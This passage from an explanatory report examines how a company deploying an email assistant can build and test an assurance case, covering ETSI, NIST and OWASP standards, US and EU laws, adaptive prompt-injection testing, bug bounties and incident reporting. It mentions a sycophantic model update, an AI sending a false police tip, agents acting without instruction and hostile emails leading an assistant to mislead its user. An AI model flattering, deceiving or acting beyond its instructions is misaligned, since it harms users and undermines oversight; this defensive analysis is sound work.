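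The company should not let the assistant change suppliers' bank details and pay invoices based on an e-mail. A fraudster who redirected a month of payments might take £400,000. The company's records hold only the old account number, so code can't distinguish a real change from a false one. If someone has to phone the supplier each time, the assistant saves little work. This decision could change if suppliers had to enter new details themselves through a login with two-factor authentication, because ordinary code could then check who made the request.

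The same limits apply after release. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's general guidance on AI risk, which says that when the risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage it.

### What the standards ask for

The European standards body ETSI published security requirements for AI in April 2025 as TS 104 223 and adopted the successor, EN 304 223, as a European standard that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) separates developers, who create or adapt a system, from system operators, who deploy it, though a company can be both.

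NIST's work is less complete. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) helps organisations decide which security outcomes to put first. NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. The planned subjects include assistants and agents, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" for AI since an executive order in September 2026). By late October, the project page offered only a concept paper and an outline on predictive AI. NIST (2026) planned to finish the series in 2027.

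OWASP has several overlapping documents. Its AI security testing guidance gives procedures for particular attacks. A broader AI Testing Guide covers the application, model, data and infrastructure. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates that guide to November 2025. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists requirements for developers and auditors to check. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new list of the top ten risks for language-model applications and a standard for controlling agents.

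| Document | Pass mark | Method | Does it require testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's baseline requirements | None | None | Yes, of anyone who claims to meet the standard |
| Megas and colleagues' draft for NIST | None | Priorities among security outcomes | No, it is voluntary |
| NIST's overlays for assistants and agents | Still to come | Still to come | Still to come |
| CAISI's advice on agent hijacking | None | Adaptive attacks, repeated attempts, separate results for each task | No |
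| OWASP's AI security testing | No number; a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given its likelihood | Step-by-step procedures | No |
| OWASP's AI Testing Guide | No overall mark | A repeatable method for many kinds of system | No |
| OWASP's verification standard | Yes or no on each requirement | Testing, inspection or audit | Only of those who adopt it |

ETSI requires ("shall") developers to test whatever they release and operators to test before they deploy. It recommends ("should") that both use independent testers, but doesn't require it. Operators may consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing protections, and ETSI warns that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk. A company could run a weak test, accept a bad result and arguably still meet the testing requirement.

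Other parts of the standard are firmer. They require a developer that can't resolve a threat to tell the operator, and the operator to tell the users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so Ruth should get a plain warning that a hostile e-mail may mislead her assistant. A separate document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system meets the standard, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That month, ETSI (2026) announced a method for automated, continuous assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that keep changing.

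The verification standard comes closest to a pass mark. OWASP's *Preface* explains that an assessor must be able to check each requirement objectively. According to SourcePulse's *AISVS by OWASP*, the standard has three levels (baseline, standard and high assurance), and the company must decide which its assistant needs.

A universal limit on attack success rates would probably do harm, because a company could meet it by using a weak attacker or allowing fewer attempts. Standards could instead require each company to state, before testing begins, the success rate it will tolerate, the kind of attacker it will use and the number of attempts it will allow. An auditor could check that the company had done this without a universal limit. OWASP's guidance covers part of this approach by telling testers to set minimum coverage in advance and to report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

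### What the law requires, and of whom

The main new American laws apply to companies that make the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish frameworks describing how they manage serious risks and to report incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

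The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't mean that an official has tested every model on sale.

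None of these duties apply to Ruth's company, which only deploys an assistant built on somebody else's model. An audit of the model's developer can't show whether the company's own mail rule works. The company's legal duties depend mostly on what it does with the assistant, and would increase if it used the assistant to rank job applicants. ETSI notes that an operator that changes a system can become a provider under the AI Act and take on a provider's heavier duties.

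Older laws also matter. The Instagram takeovers at Meta are listed in Maine's ordinary data breach register because they affected people's accounts. If a leaked price agreement contains no personal data, the company's duty to tell the supplier would probably come from their contract, since the leak would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident.

### Can the case become mere paperwork?

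The people who write an assurance case often want the release to go ahead, and they choose the claim, the tests and the tolerance. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) gives an example of how this can go wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so their work became a box-ticking exercise.

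AI developers can make the same mistake. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts about it. A written case might have recorded those doubts, but OpenAI already knew about them.

Independent testers are the most common remedy, and there is evidence that they find more weaknesses. On the model from late 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used in developing it. Formal independence is not enough, though. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case. A tester who hopes for more work from the product team has a reason to be lenient. Ruth's company would do better to have the testers choose their own attacks and report to whoever will accept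 the risk.

Disclosing the test methods lets other people check the testers' work. Because the benchmark and its recorded runs were open to inspection, Shaw could discover that 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent. Publishing every successful attack would help attackers, but Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of public documents and sharing those details with auditors.

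A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they find, so it rewards people for proving the case wrong. The prizes offered in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose results CAISI helped to analyse, came to less than $5 for each successful attack, although many of the attacks were near copies. If the company pays only for faults in code, the bounty gives nobody a reason to report an e-mail that makes the assistant lie to Ruth. ETSI requires a published policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, but it doesn't require payment.

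Incident reports can test a case against what happened after release, but only if someone notices the incidents and passes them on. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, reports that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and that OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days. A 72-hour reporting deadline does not shorten the time it takes to notice an incident.

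The column also criticises the voluntary incident-handling practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. Such an attack would normally still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but a company that counted only control incidents would miss the attacks its assurance case is about. NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incidents, and according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the revision may cover attacks on AI systems and harmful malfunctions in separate parts.

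Ruth's company can count misleading summaries itself without waiting for a regulator. In its case for release, it predicted about 60 a year. If staff find 60 in the first month, whoever accepted the risk should switch the function off until someone can explain the difference.
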